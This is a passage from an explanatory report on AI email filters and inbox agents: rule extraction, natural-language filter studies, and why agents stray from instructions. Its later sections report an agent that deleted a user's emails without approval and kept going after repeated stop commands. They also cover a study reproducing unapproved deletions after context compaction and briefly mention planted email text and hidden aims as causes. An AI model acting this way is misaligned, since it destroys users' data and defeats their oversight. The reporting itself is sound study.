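Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, looked inside the model for something better than the message's words to build rules from. They trained small language models on one task each, such as recognizing spam, then kept them fixed. Their program, J-Miner, learns rules that reproduce a model's decisions, whether or not those decisions are correct.

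A language model processes text in layers, with an internal state at each layer for every piece of the text. J-Miner uses the Jacobian lens to convert a state into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary, and keeps the three highest-scoring words. If "click" is among them anywhere in the layers it examines, the variable "click" is on for that message. J-Miner compares how often each variable is on in messages the classifier labels as spam and in other messages, and selects the 16 variables with the largest differences. It then fits a weight for each and adds up the weights of those that are on, much as Priority Inbox did with its features.

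For comparison, the researchers built rules in the same way from words in the message itself. The table shows how often each kind of rule matched the classifier's decisions on new messages. Always giving the classifier's most common answer would have matched 50% to 57% of them, depending on the task.

| Task | 16 words from the message | 16 internal variables |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 92.3% | 98.3% |
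| Formal or informal language | 78.7% | 95.3% |
| Toxic comments | 61.0% | 90.5% |
| Film reviews | 69.8% | 89.5% |
| Sentiment | 62.3% | 84.3% |
| Sarcasm | 66.3% | 75.0% |

Adding more words to the rules didn't close the gap. Sarcasm was left out of this comparison because too few words were common enough. On the other five tasks, rules with 32 words reproduced an average of 74.6% of the classifiers' decisions, compared with 91.6% for rules with 16 internal variables and 80.4% for rules with just one. Spam was again the easiest task for rules based on ordinary words, and 32 words were enough to reproduce 94.0% of the decisions.

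The result suggests that a classifier's decisions can follow a fairly simple pattern even if no short list of keywords describes them. The complicated part is how the classifier derives the variables from the text.

### Whether the owner could inspect such a rule

When a spam rule adds weight for "click" and "cash", those names describe states inside the model, so the rule is harder to interpret than a keyword rule, even though it looks as readable. On average, a variable's name appeared in the text only 9.8% of the times the variable was on. Gao and colleagues give the example "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", which the classifier correctly judged negative. The variables "bad" and "worse" were on, but the word "soooo" had also turned on "amazing". In a toxic comment, the words "dark" and "shameless" turned on the variable "hate".

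Someone with only the email therefore couldn't apply the rule. They would also need the classifier and the software that reads its states, and anyone who can run the classifier already has its decision. In the previous section's terms, the rule is partly readable and often faithful, but it isn't predictable for someone who has only the email.

It could still be useful for an audit. If "school" had a large negative weight in a filter, the parent would have good reason to investigate. The variables also seem to be somewhat connected to what drives the decision. The researchers took the variable that contributed most to a rule's score and deleted the words it came from. In the spam task, this moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they deleted the same number of words at random. Across the six tasks, the average difference was 12 percentage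 points. These results are modest support for the connection, since deleting a word can affect several variables at once.

Gao and colleagues also tried to run the rules without the original classifier. They trained a smaller model to predict from the text which of the 16 variables would be on, and fed its predictions into the unchanged rule. Fidelity averaged 91.1% across the six tasks. When they also trained this model to match the classifier's final answers, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but its predictions of the variables became less accurate, with all 16 right for only 17% of messages. A user who read the variables behind a decision would often see the right decision with partly wrong reasons.

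An inbox agent is also very different from these classifiers. Most of the tests used a model with 0.8 billion parameters that was trained for one task and could only output a label. An agent typically uses a much larger general-purpose model, and its decisions can depend on the owner's instruction, the operator's hidden text and earlier messages. If the parent changed her instruction from "anything about the school" to "only urgent things about the school", rules learned under the old instruction could immediately stop matching the agent's decisions. J-Miner also needs access to a model's internal states, which users of products such as ChatGPT don't have. The fidelity figures therefore show what is possible with a small, fixed classifier and aren't estimates for an agent.

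### Why 97% agreement may not be enough

Suppose the parent's agent shows her 25 of 200 messages, including all six about her lease, and her rules agree with the agent on 194 of the 200. The rules have 97% fidelity, but the six disagreements may all be about her lease.

| Messages | Number | Same decision | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mail | 150 | 150 | 100% |
| School | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Other people | 32 | 32 | 100% |
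| Lease | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| **Total** | **200** | **194** | **97%** |

This could happen if her landlord hired a letting agency that writes about "your home" and never uses the words "lease" or "tenancy". The AI agent would still recognize that these messages are about her lease, but if she had replaced it with rules learned from the landlord's old mail, the rules would miss them all.

The opposite disagreement is more dangerous if she uses the rules to understand the agent. If the rules show all lease mail but the agent has started to hide it, she would read the lease rule, see the 97%, and feel safe leaving that mail to the agent.

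It helps to measure agreement separately on the messages the agent shows, because almost any filter would agree on the bulk mail, and that can hide disagreements in the overall figure. In the table's example, the rules show only 19 of the 25 messages the agent shows, or 76%. Cohen's figure of nearly 98% agreement has the same weakness, because some of the conference folders in that test may have held as few as 22 of the 2,162 messages. Two programs could disagree about every message in a folder that small and still agree on 99% of the mail.

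Disagreements can also cluster around a model's mistakes, which are the decisions an owner most needs to understand. J-Miner's spam rule matched the classifier on 295 of 300 test messages, but three of the five disagreements were among the six messages the classifier got wrong. Six errors is a small sample, but across all six tasks the rules reproduced only 66% of the classifiers' 281 errors, well below their overall fidelity. This is partly because the rules were often right where the classifier was wrong, which would be useful if they replaced the classifier but hides its errors when they are used to explain it.

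The parent could measure fidelity separately for each kind of mail she cares about, but this takes a long time for kinds that arrive rarely. She gets about 24 lease messages in four weeks. Even if the rules and the agent agreed on all 24, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 12%. She could get an answer sooner by running both on a year or two of old lease mail, including some from before the landlord changed how he wrote.

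## Plain-language instructions as filters

The parent could also skip the rules and give her agent a plain-language instruction. "Anything about the lease that matters" can catch a message about "your tenancy" or "your home" even though she never listed those words. But how the agent handles a message also depends on the language model, the rest of the prompt and any examples. The company that runs the agent can change the model or the prompt without her noticing.

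### What goes into each decision

Sorting a message doesn't change the model's weights, so the model interprets the user's instruction afresh for each new message, unless the software adds a record of earlier decisions to the prompt.

Other text in a prompt can change the effect of an instruction. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, built a tool that removes YouTube comments matching a user's description. The tool added its own instruction that a comment must "completely" satisfy the description to match. Someone who asked it to remove "insults and threats" might find that a comment with an insult but no threat stayed up, and they could not tell why from their own wording. In an example from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an email agent archived four messages it should have forwarded or flagged, under a prompt in which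 messages about billing complaints counted against the agent's performance.

Other messages in the same prompt can also affect how a model judges a message. To save time, Wang's tool sent comments to the model ten at a time. In a pilot version, the researchers also put all of a user's descriptions into one prompt, but the model sometimes skipped comments or ignored a description, so they had it apply each description separately. The parent's full wish could have the same problem, because it covers unanswered mail, the lease and the school in one sentence. The system in *Promptimizer* judges comments in batches of five. It repeats each batch five times, in a different order each time, and takes a majority vote, because a comment's position and its neighbours can affect the result.

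The same prompt can produce different answers from one run to the next. *Measure Before You Train* reports a test in which Gemma 4, a Google model, sorted 115 of the owner's emails into types using one-line definitions. With the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, it got 89, 92 and 91 right on three runs, so at least three emails received different answers.

The form of the question had a larger effect. The same study tested Jev, a model that outputs probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of text. When the researcher asked whether an email was noise and defined both "yes" and "no", Jev was right 78% of the time. When the researcher left out the definitions and asked only for the probability of "yes", it was right 68% of the time. When the question was whether an email needed a reply, the shorter form did slightly better, at 83% against 79%.

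### Three readings of one sentence

"Anything about the lease that matters" has at least three reasonable readings. The model could show only lease messages with a request for the parent, or only those that change the terms of her lease. It could also show every message about the lease, treating the lease itself as what matters. The table applies these readings to an invented week of six lease messages.

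| Message | Asks her to act | Changes the terms | Everything about the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lease renewal", to sign by Friday | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| "Lease: rent from January", an increase | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| "Lease: inspection", asking her to pick a time | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
| "Signed lease", a copy for her files | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| "Your tenancy", asking for her new phone number | Shown | Hidden | Shown |
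| "Tenancy deposit", with new conditions for its return | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| **Shown in total** | **3** | **3** | **6** |

Only the renewal fits both narrow readings. The parent wants all six messages. She needs the signed copy because the school has asked her for proof of address, which the model could not learn from that email. Under either narrow reading, she misses three of her 20 important messages that week. She has little reason to suspect this, because the three she sees are clearly about the lease and worth reading.

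A keyword rule that misses "tenancy" misses it every time, so the user has a fair chance of finding the pattern. But a model that reinterprets a plain-language instruction each time may treat a rent increase as important one month and a similar notice as routine the next.

She could write "show me everything about the lease" instead. That avoids the vague word "matters", but "about" is still somewhat vague. If a neighbour emails to ask whether her rent is going up too, sensible people could disagree on whether that email is about the lease.

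Examples can help if she chooses them well. The renewal fits all three readings, so it would not distinguish between them, even though it is the obvious example to give. The rent increase rules out the first reading. The signed copy is the best of the six because only the widest reading covers it, but it is also the one she is least likely to think of.

### The same sentence under a new model

AI companies often replace their models, and a new model can interpret an existing instruction differently. A filter rule works the same way after an update to the mail program, unless somebody changes the rule language.

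Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this for search results in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They used the same two prompts with successive versions of several models. Each model graded a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted how often the grade exactly matched a person's. The table shows the results for two collections of queries.

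| Change of model | Prompt | 2019 queries | 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct grading | 55.8% to 35.6% | 60.3% to 38.7% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | List of questions | 39.0% to 45.1% | 50.4% to 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct grading | 45.0% to 46.7% | 51.6% to 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | List of questions | 52.6% to 52.3% | 62.6% to 61.3% |

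Switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini lowered the score by about 20 percentage points with one prompt and raised it slightly with the other. A user therefore can't tell from a model's general reputation whether her own instruction will work better or worse with it. Large changes are unlikely to be due to chance, because the scores barely moved when the researchers repeated the test three times with each Gemini Flash model.

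These figures probably overstate the effect on an inbox. A filter only shows or hides a message, so a change from grade 2 to grade 3 might make no difference. The reasons for the lost matches are still relevant, though. Yu and colleagues had a Gemini model compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash versions in cases where the newer one had gone wrong, and checked 50 of its verdicts themselves. With the direct prompt, the newer model had given too much weight to one detail in 31% of cases and interpreted the criteria too strictly in 14%. A stricter model could easily switch from the widest reading of the parent's sentence to one of the narrow ones.

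An updated model can score better on average and still make new mistakes. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. On one programming test, the old models had solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. They tried several warning signs, such as low confidence, but none worked best for every task and update. They tested fairly small models whose internal workings can be inspected, unlike those of the models in most commercial agents.

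Suppose the parent's agent finds 16 of her 20 important messages, and 18 after an update. The agent's recall has risen from 80% to 90%. But the two messages it now misses may be the ones about the rent increase and the deposit, which the old version always showed her, and she may have stopped looking for them herself.

Requirements that a user leaves unstated are the most likely to be missed. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests using 60 requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, with some left out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. After a model update, however, performance on 5.9% of the unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, nearly twice the share for stated ones. The models were also poor at guessing requirements that apply only under certain conditions,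 and wishes about email are often conditional, such as "only if I haven't already replied".

Stating every requirement isn't a good solution either. In the study, performance on the stated requirements fell by as much as 19% as more were added to the prompt, up to a total of 19. The study used older models and writing tasks, and newer models may cope better with long instructions. The parent could still sensibly spell out the few things she would most hate to miss, such as changes to the rent, and leave the obvious advertisements to the model.

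### Thirty-seven people try three methods

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of plain-language instructions with the alternatives. They recruited 37 people without programming experience, mostly undergraduates at two American universities, and asked them to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each person labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove". They tested each filter against the labels of the person who made it. For half of the comments, no more than 75% of people chose the same label.

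Each person then spent 15 minutes with each of three tools, in random order:

- With the labelling tool, they marked comments to keep or remove, and a conventional classifier learned from the marks. It chose the comments it was least sure about for them to label next.
- With the rule tool, they listed phrases to remove and exceptions to keep. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the tool could catch variant spellings such as "coooool".
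- With the prompt tool, they described unwanted comments in ordinary language and could add examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 applied the descriptions.

In this study, recall is the share of unwanted comments that a filter removed, and precision is the share of removed comments that the person wanted removed. The table shows the average differences between the finished filters, in points out of 100. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

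| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared with rules | +0.1 | −2.3 | +23.2* | +10.5* |
| Prompts compared with labelling | −0.3 | +7.4 | +20.5* | +14.1* |
| Rules compared with labelling | −0.4 | +9.7* | −2.7 | +3.6 |

Prompts scored higher on F1, which combines precision and recall, almost entirely because they caught more of the unwanted comments. They were no more accurate overall, which matters a great deal for email. People wanted to remove 35 of their 100 comments on average, so with 23 extra points of recall, prompts removed about eight more unwanted comments. If accuracy stayed the same, they must also have removed about eight more comments that people wanted to keep.

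That may be a fair trade in a comment section, where one participant didn't mind losing a few good posts because there were always plenty of others. In an inbox, one of the eight could be the lease renewal. The parent can reduce this risk by describing what she wants to see rather than hide. Many participants noticed that the model applied their descriptions broadly. Applied this way, "hide school newsletters" could hide a pick-up change, while "show me school changes" would only add a few lunch menus.

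The prompts worked quickly and then stopped improving. On average, people reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. Prompts led rules by 27.7 points of recall after five minutes, but the lead shrank to 23.2 points by the end because the rules kept improving. Precision hardly improved with prompts. People found it harder to narrow their existing descriptions and tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead.

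Some users tried to narrow a description and failed. One couldn't get the model to distinguish threats from harmless uses of "shoot" or "kill". Another couldn't work out why it had removed "Jessica is the best". A third pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the model still let that comment through. Several people ended up writing prompts that looked like keyword rules, with a list of insults to remove. They hoped the model would recognize other spellings of those words without also removing milder language.

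Participants disagreed about which tool they would rather use in real life, and the differences in their rankings were not significant. They found labelling easiest when they could recognize an unwanted comment but couldn't define it. Prompts suited general wishes they could put into words, such as removing calls for violence. Rules suited particular subjects; one participant said that if a bombing had affected her personally, she would block comments about it with a short list of words. Some preferred rules because they could see what went into them, even though they thought prompts caught more.

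The parent's wishes differ in the same way. She can name the landlord in a rule and describe a changed pick-up time in a sentence. To find the mail she needs to answer, she might do better to label a few dozen old messages, since she can recognize such mail more easily than she can define it.

### Getting people to say what they mean

Wang's participants wrote their descriptions with little help. *BYOC* (Bohra, Verkes and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to help people write theirs. This early study is especially useful because its thirty participants each built a filter for their own real email, to separate important messages from unimportant ones. They started by describing the two groups, then went through ten emails. For each email, the model generated three questions, such as whether messages about health counted as important. The participant answered them, labelled the email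 and explained the label, and the model revised the descriptions.

The researchers tested the results on ten other emails per person, 300 in all.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own descriptions | 66.7% |
| The same, with long emails summarized | 71.0% |
| With labelled examples added | 74.7% |
| One model trained on everyone's labels | 78.3% |
| Descriptions revised through questions | 90.0% |

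In the study, 36% of the emails were important, so a filter that labeled everything unimportant would have been right about 64% of the time. People's own descriptions were barely more accurate. Participants said the questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten. The shared model's lower score also suggests that people disagree about what is important. For example, one person might want every appointment while another wants only mail from work.

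The 90% accuracy figure doesn't show how many important messages the filter missed, which is what an inbox owner would most want to know. The filter made 30 errors. Depending on how many of those were important messages it called unimportant, it could have missed anywhere from none to more than a quarter of the important mail. The researchers worked at or with Bardeen, which sells the tool, and recruited participants through people they knew.

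*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports the idea that questions help. In it, 400 people described the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose their own feeds. People often don't foresee all the choices involved, such as how much sarcasm they want in a feed of light humour. Some participants then revised their description in an interview with a language model, answering questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. Others got similar advice but revised their description alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed produced by the interview, 29% preferred their original and 23% had no preference. Among those who worked alone, preferences were split almost evenly.

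The interview helped, but nearly three in ten people liked their feed less afterwards. Someone asked about a case they have never considered may state a preference they don't really hold.

People also need a way to correct a filter once it is running. Promptimizer divides a description into a general statement, a list of things to catch and a list of things to leave alone. It groups the filter's mistakes by their likely cause, suggests a change to one item in the lists and estimates how many mistakes the change would fix or introduce. The user can pick a suggestion, explain a particular mistake or edit the text directly. In a lab study, 16 people compared this with a program that rewrote the whole description from their labels.

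All 16 participants preferred to steer the changes themselves, although they found it mentally demanding. They found the revised descriptions easier to understand and often thought their filters worked better, but the two methods performed about equally well on 100 test comments. The researchers suggest that people may have fixed the mistakes they cared about most, which a small test could miss, but acknowledge that the effort may also have biased people in favour of their own work. A parent who has spent an evening correcting her agent could likewise feel confident in it without good evidence that it has improved.

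Ten YouTube creators then used Puffin, the tool built on this method, for three weeks. They made 41 filters, 23 to deal with unwanted comments and 18 to find welcome ones, such as ideas for videos. One creator realized while labeling examples that his preferences were less clear than he had thought. Creators wanted close control over filters that removed comments from public view, but were happy with less control over filters that only collected comments for them to read. Six of the ten were interested in continuing to use Puffin, and most of the others had too few comments to need it.

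The filters failed when a decision depended on information outside the comment. Puffin couldn't judge whether a comment was relevant to a video because it had no information about the video. One creator's filter for personal attacks couldn't distinguish insults aimed at her from insults between viewers. An email agent similarly lacks information about anything the parent has settled in person.

*Bonsai* (2025) reports a similar trade-off between control and effort. Fifteen Bluesky users spent several weeks with a tool that builds feeds from ordinary language. They could express more specific preferences than before, but the feeds took more effort to set up and raised their expectations for what they would see. Some enjoyed this, while others found it tiring.

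### Typed filters in products

Some commercial products, including ChatGPT's email trigger and Outlook's Prioritize my inbox, already accept filters written as sentences. Reddit's Rules Hub applies a community's written rules to posts. NewsBlur, a service for following news sites and blogs, added plain-language filters in April 2026 and describes how they work in unusual detail.

According to NewsBlur's *Natural language text and image classifiers*, a user types a description such as "product launch announcements" and chooses whether to highlight or hide matching stories. The user can test the description on one story before saving it. NewsBlur then applies the saved filter to recent stories within seconds, so the user can see its effect on old stories as well as new ones. The filter can cover one site, a folder, or everything.

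A coloured label above each matching story shows which description it matched. This helps someone with several filters find the sentence to edit, but the label doesn't show which part of the story led the model to its decision. The parent could learn that "anything about the lease that matters" had let through a furniture advertisement and still not know whether the cause was the word "rental" or something else.

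A filter meant to highlight stories can also hide those the model classifies as clearly the opposite of the description, which could surprise users. A reader who asked for "practical cooking techniques, not restaurant reviews" would probably be pleased to have the reviews hidden. But a parent who asked to highlight urgent school news might not expect the filter to hide a school notice because the model classified it as the opposite of urgent.

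NewsBlur charges roughly a tenth of a cent to check one story against one description. At that price, checking the parent's 200 weekly messages against one description would cost about 20 cents a week. Puffin cost its researchers $20 to $30 per creator per week, but it used an older model and judged every comment five times, and many more times whenever somebody revised a filter. NewsBlur users can set a monthly spending limit. When they reach it, the service stops classifying new stories until the next billing cycle, so a filter that hides sponsored posts would let them through.

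On Bluesky, users can build feeds with outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. Popowski and colleagues describe these tools as combining building blocks such as keywords, authors and topics. They report that in Graze, a language model judges some of the topics and qualities. Tens of thousands of feeds are available, and some have tens of thousands of users. YouTube's controls are simpler: creators can list blocked words and adjust the threshold at which its filter catches inappropriate comments, but YouTube still defines "inappropriate".

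*PILOT* (2025) tests another use for typed requests. In this prototype for social media feeds, a language model turns a request into suggested settings, such as keywords to hide, and nothing changes until the user accepts them. The model never scores or reorders posts, but it does tag them by topic, so a setting that relies on a tag still depends on the model's judgment. If the parent typed "keep me up to date on the flat", such a tool might suggest showing all mail from her landlord, and she could see what the setting would do before accepting it.

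### From comments to email

Wang's comparison, Promptimizer, the Bluesky studies and PILOT all concern social media, and there are good reasons to expect different results in an inbox. Comments are usually short and make sense to a stranger, while an email may depend on an attachment or on years of acquaintance. People in the lab studies also judged comments for an imaginary channel, so their mistakes had no consequences.

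Wang's comments and the parent's inbox also differ in their mix of wanted and unwanted items. People wanted to keep 65 in 100 of Wang's comments. If a filter hid 90% of unwanted items and 10% of wanted ones, about 94% of the comments it showed would be wanted. In the parent's inbox, where only 20 of 200 weekly messages matter, the same filter would show her 18 messages that matter and 18 that don't, and hide two that matter.

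*Measure Before You Train* provides some direct evidence from email, though from only one inbox. It compares several language models, each given short definitions, with a simple classifier trained on about 200 of the owner's labels. On 231 emails, the classifier correctly judged whether a message needed a reply 83% of the time. The best general-purpose language model scored 81%, and always answering "no" would have scored 74%.

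The ranking changed when the study measured what an agent would do with these answers. An agent using the classifier would have ignored about 12 of the 68 emails that needed a reply or a task (18%), compared with about three (4%) for one using the best language model. Lowering the classifier's threshold for acting reduced its misses to seven. When the study assigned a penalty to every kind of mistake, it found no significant difference between the leading systems. The owner had set many of the correct labels by reviewing a model's suggestions, which may have favoured the language models, but two people who labelled 60 of the emails from scratch mostly agreed with the owner.

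## How agents depart from their instructions

Suppose the parent's agent shows her every notice about her rent for three months and then archives one. She can't tell why from the archived message. At least five causes could produce this result, and they are easiest to tell apart by what would have prevented each.

| Cause | What happened to the rent notice | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
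| Misapplied instruction | The model had her instruction but judged that the notice didn't matter | Clearer or fewer instructions, or a more capable model |
| Lost instruction | The software had dropped her instruction from the prompt | Putting the instruction in every prompt |
| Conflicting order | Hidden text from the operator told the agent to play down rent disputes | Removing that text, or a model that puts the user first |
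| Planted text | The model treated words in somebody's email as an instruction | Keeping that email from influencing other decisions |
| An aim of the model's own | The model hid the notice for a purpose nobody gave it | Different training |

Agents depart from their instructions for different reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A better model won't help if the software has dropped the user's instruction, and repeating the instruction may not help if the operator has ordered the agent to hide rent disputes. Text planted in an email is a risk because the model receives the user's instruction and strangers' emails in the same prompt and may fail to tell them apart.

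### Following many instructions at once

A model may misapply an instruction because the wording is ambiguous or because it has too many instructions to follow. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test of the second problem. A model must write a business report that includes up to 500 listed words, and a program counts how many appear. When the list had 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Two of the strongest, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more and then declined, while weaker models began to miss words much sooner. Most errors were omissions. With lists of 150 to 200 words, models were more likely to miss words near the end.

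Newer models have made these figures obsolete. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents, repeated the test in 2026 (*Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*). Several newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of 5,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half of 2,000.

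These good results may not carry over to a parent's thirty mail preferences, because including a word is an unusually simple instruction. It always applies, and the model only has to write the word somewhere. "Show me school notices that change a pick-up time" applies to a few messages a month, and the model has to recognize them. Arize accepts that its result doesn't prove that models follow every kind of instruction in a long list.

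Tests with more varied instructions give worse results. Vasileva's *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* reports that 14 models, given between one and 12 constraints on a text, stopped complying reliably beyond five or six. Compliance deteriorated 2.4 times as fast for constraints on relations as for constraints on individual words, which is another reason not to rely on word lists as a guide to email.

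Vasileva also found that the failures were almost independent, meaning that breaking one constraint hardly changed the chance of breaking another. If a model follows each of k instructions with probability p, its chance of following all of them is then roughly

chance of following all = p^k

| Chance of following each instruction | All of 6 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 45% |
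| 95% | 74% | 36% | 2% |

The formula is only a guide. The chance of following each instruction can fall as the list grows, and the performance of Vasileva's models levelled off at about 16% instead of falling towards zero.

Two recent tests seem to contradict each other, partly because they score models differently. Arize counted the share of instructions a model followed, while Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, counted only answers that followed every rule. Eliav gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules on things such as length, forbidden words and the exact opening of the text. With 80 rules, no model produced a single answer that followed them all. A model that followed 76 of the 80 rules in every answer would score 95% on Arize's measure and zero on Eliav's.

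For an inbox, the first measure is usually closer to what the owner experiences. Even if the parent has written 80 preferences, a message from the landlord involves perhaps two or three of them, and it doesn't matter to her that the agent would have mishandled a newsletter. But the prompt also contains the operator's instructions, which she has no way to count. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a 2025 test built from the instructions of real agent applications, which were long and often conditional. The best model followed fewer than 30% of them completely.

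Kutomanov's own experiment tries to measure the limit precisely. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another throughout a meaningless text, so each replacement is either right or wrong. GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly small model, could handle 37 or 38 such rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only about half as many when every word needed replacing. The same list of rules can therefore be harder to follow when its rules apply more often, which suggests that a busy week of school and lease mail could be harder for an agent than a quiet one.

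### Long conversations

Some email software starts a new prompt for every message and includes the owner's instruction each time, so the instruction is no harder to follow on the five-hundredth email than on the first. Other agents continue one long conversation, in which the instruction gets further from each new message.

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested the second situation with simulated 50-turn conversations. The constraints came from real requests to chatbots, such as making every reply snarky. Ten of the eleven models had open weights, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best.

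| Constraints | Average fall in accuracy by turn 50 | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added over time | 63% | 40% |

Adding instructions gradually did more damage than giving them all at once, and people tend to instruct inbox agents gradually. The parent would probably start with one instruction and add another whenever the agent annoyed her.

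A language model judged the replies, which can make the scores unreliable. In one earlier test that Kutomanov describes, a judge model scored compliance with ten instructions at 66% when a program found only 21%. Canaverde's judge did much better, getting about 94% right on examples with known answers, and its errors were mostly failing replies that had complied. The tested models' true accuracy may therefore have been somewhat higher, but this wouldn't explain why it fell over time. A more important limitation is that these models were mostly smaller or older than those in leading products.

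Better models start out more accurate but can still lose much of their accuracy as constraints accumulate. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), which adds constraints over ten turns, accuracy fell from 72% to 6% for a small model and from 93% to 40% for gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that was more accurate throughout.

Agents may be most likely to stop following instructions that forbid something. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require an action, such as adding a status line to each reply, with rules that forbid one. In the worst case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the prohibitions 73% of the time at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, while its compliance with the required actions stayed at 100%. The paper suggests that this is because a required action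 leaves a visible trace in every reply, which the model copies in the next one, while a prohibition leaves no trace to copy.

The evidence on prohibitions is mixed. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment in which models had to solve a second, harder task while following their instructions, and their compliance with prohibitions barely fell. Compliance may depend more on the length of a conversation than on the difficulty of the work.

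This gives the parent a reason to prefer instructions with visible results. "List every message from the landlord in my morning summary" produces a list, while obeying "Don't archive anything from the landlord" leaves no trace. Each summary would also reinforce the rule. Repetition seems to help generally. Kutomanov describes another experiment, from 2024, in which repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by 22 percentage points. In Canaverde's tests, accuracy returned to its original level when the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, but then fell faster than before.

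### The agent that deleted Summer Yue's email

In all of these tests, the instruction was still in the conversation. Software can also remove it, which is how Summer Yue explains what happened to her email in February 2026. Yue, a director at Meta, works on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. She was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at her home.

According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had managed a test inbox well for weeks before Yue let it into her real one. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began removing emails in bulk.

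A screenshot Yue posted shows the agent's commands and her attempts to stop it. One command included a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on the agent's "keep list". At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Goldman reported that she lost her entire inbox, but The Daily Star says the agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails, which fits the screenshot better.

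Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger context compaction, and that the resulting summary omitted her original instruction. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this explanation to her and mentions no independent examination of the agent's records. The explanation is plausible, because the comment about a keep list suggests that the agent still had the task of clearing the inbox and some of its earlier work, and had lost only the condition that it should wait.

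Compaction is a weaker explanation for why the agent didn't stop. Yue sent the new messages after the deletions had begun, so the summary can't have dropped them. The software may have held them back until the running task ended, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. A stop button that doesn't depend on the model would fix either problem, but better summaries would not.

Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She seems too hard on herself, since trying an agent on a small inbox first is sensible and most people wouldn't bother. But if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, no amount of testing on it could have revealed the fault.

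### What compaction leaves out

In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues re-created Yue's situation 100 times with an agent running gpt-oss-120b. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions and not to act until told. The software compacted the conversation when it reached 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't approve any deletions.

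| Stage | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction restated | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). This difference shows that losing the instruction made deletions much more likely. It is better evidence than the rise from 0 to 30 sessions with deletions, because the user said "continue" only after compaction, and a model might take that word as permission.

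Restating the instruction cut the number of sessions with deletions by more than half, but 13 is still a lot for an agent that has just been told to wait. One possible reason is that restating the instruction doesn't correct other errors in the session's summary. In one session, the summary had dropped the instruction and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails.

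Wang and colleagues then tested several summarizing methods on other long conversations into which they had inserted a rule. On average the summaries kept only 17% of these rules, but the results varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. More rules survived when the conversations were shorter, including about 90% in one set that the software summarized at 10,000 tokens.

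The 17% is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary inbox agent. The researchers built many of the conversations by joining unrelated ones together, so a rule from the beginning could look irrelevant by the end. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, in which the users gave 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them, but the ones it dropped were far from random.

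| Kind of instruction | Dropped from the summary |
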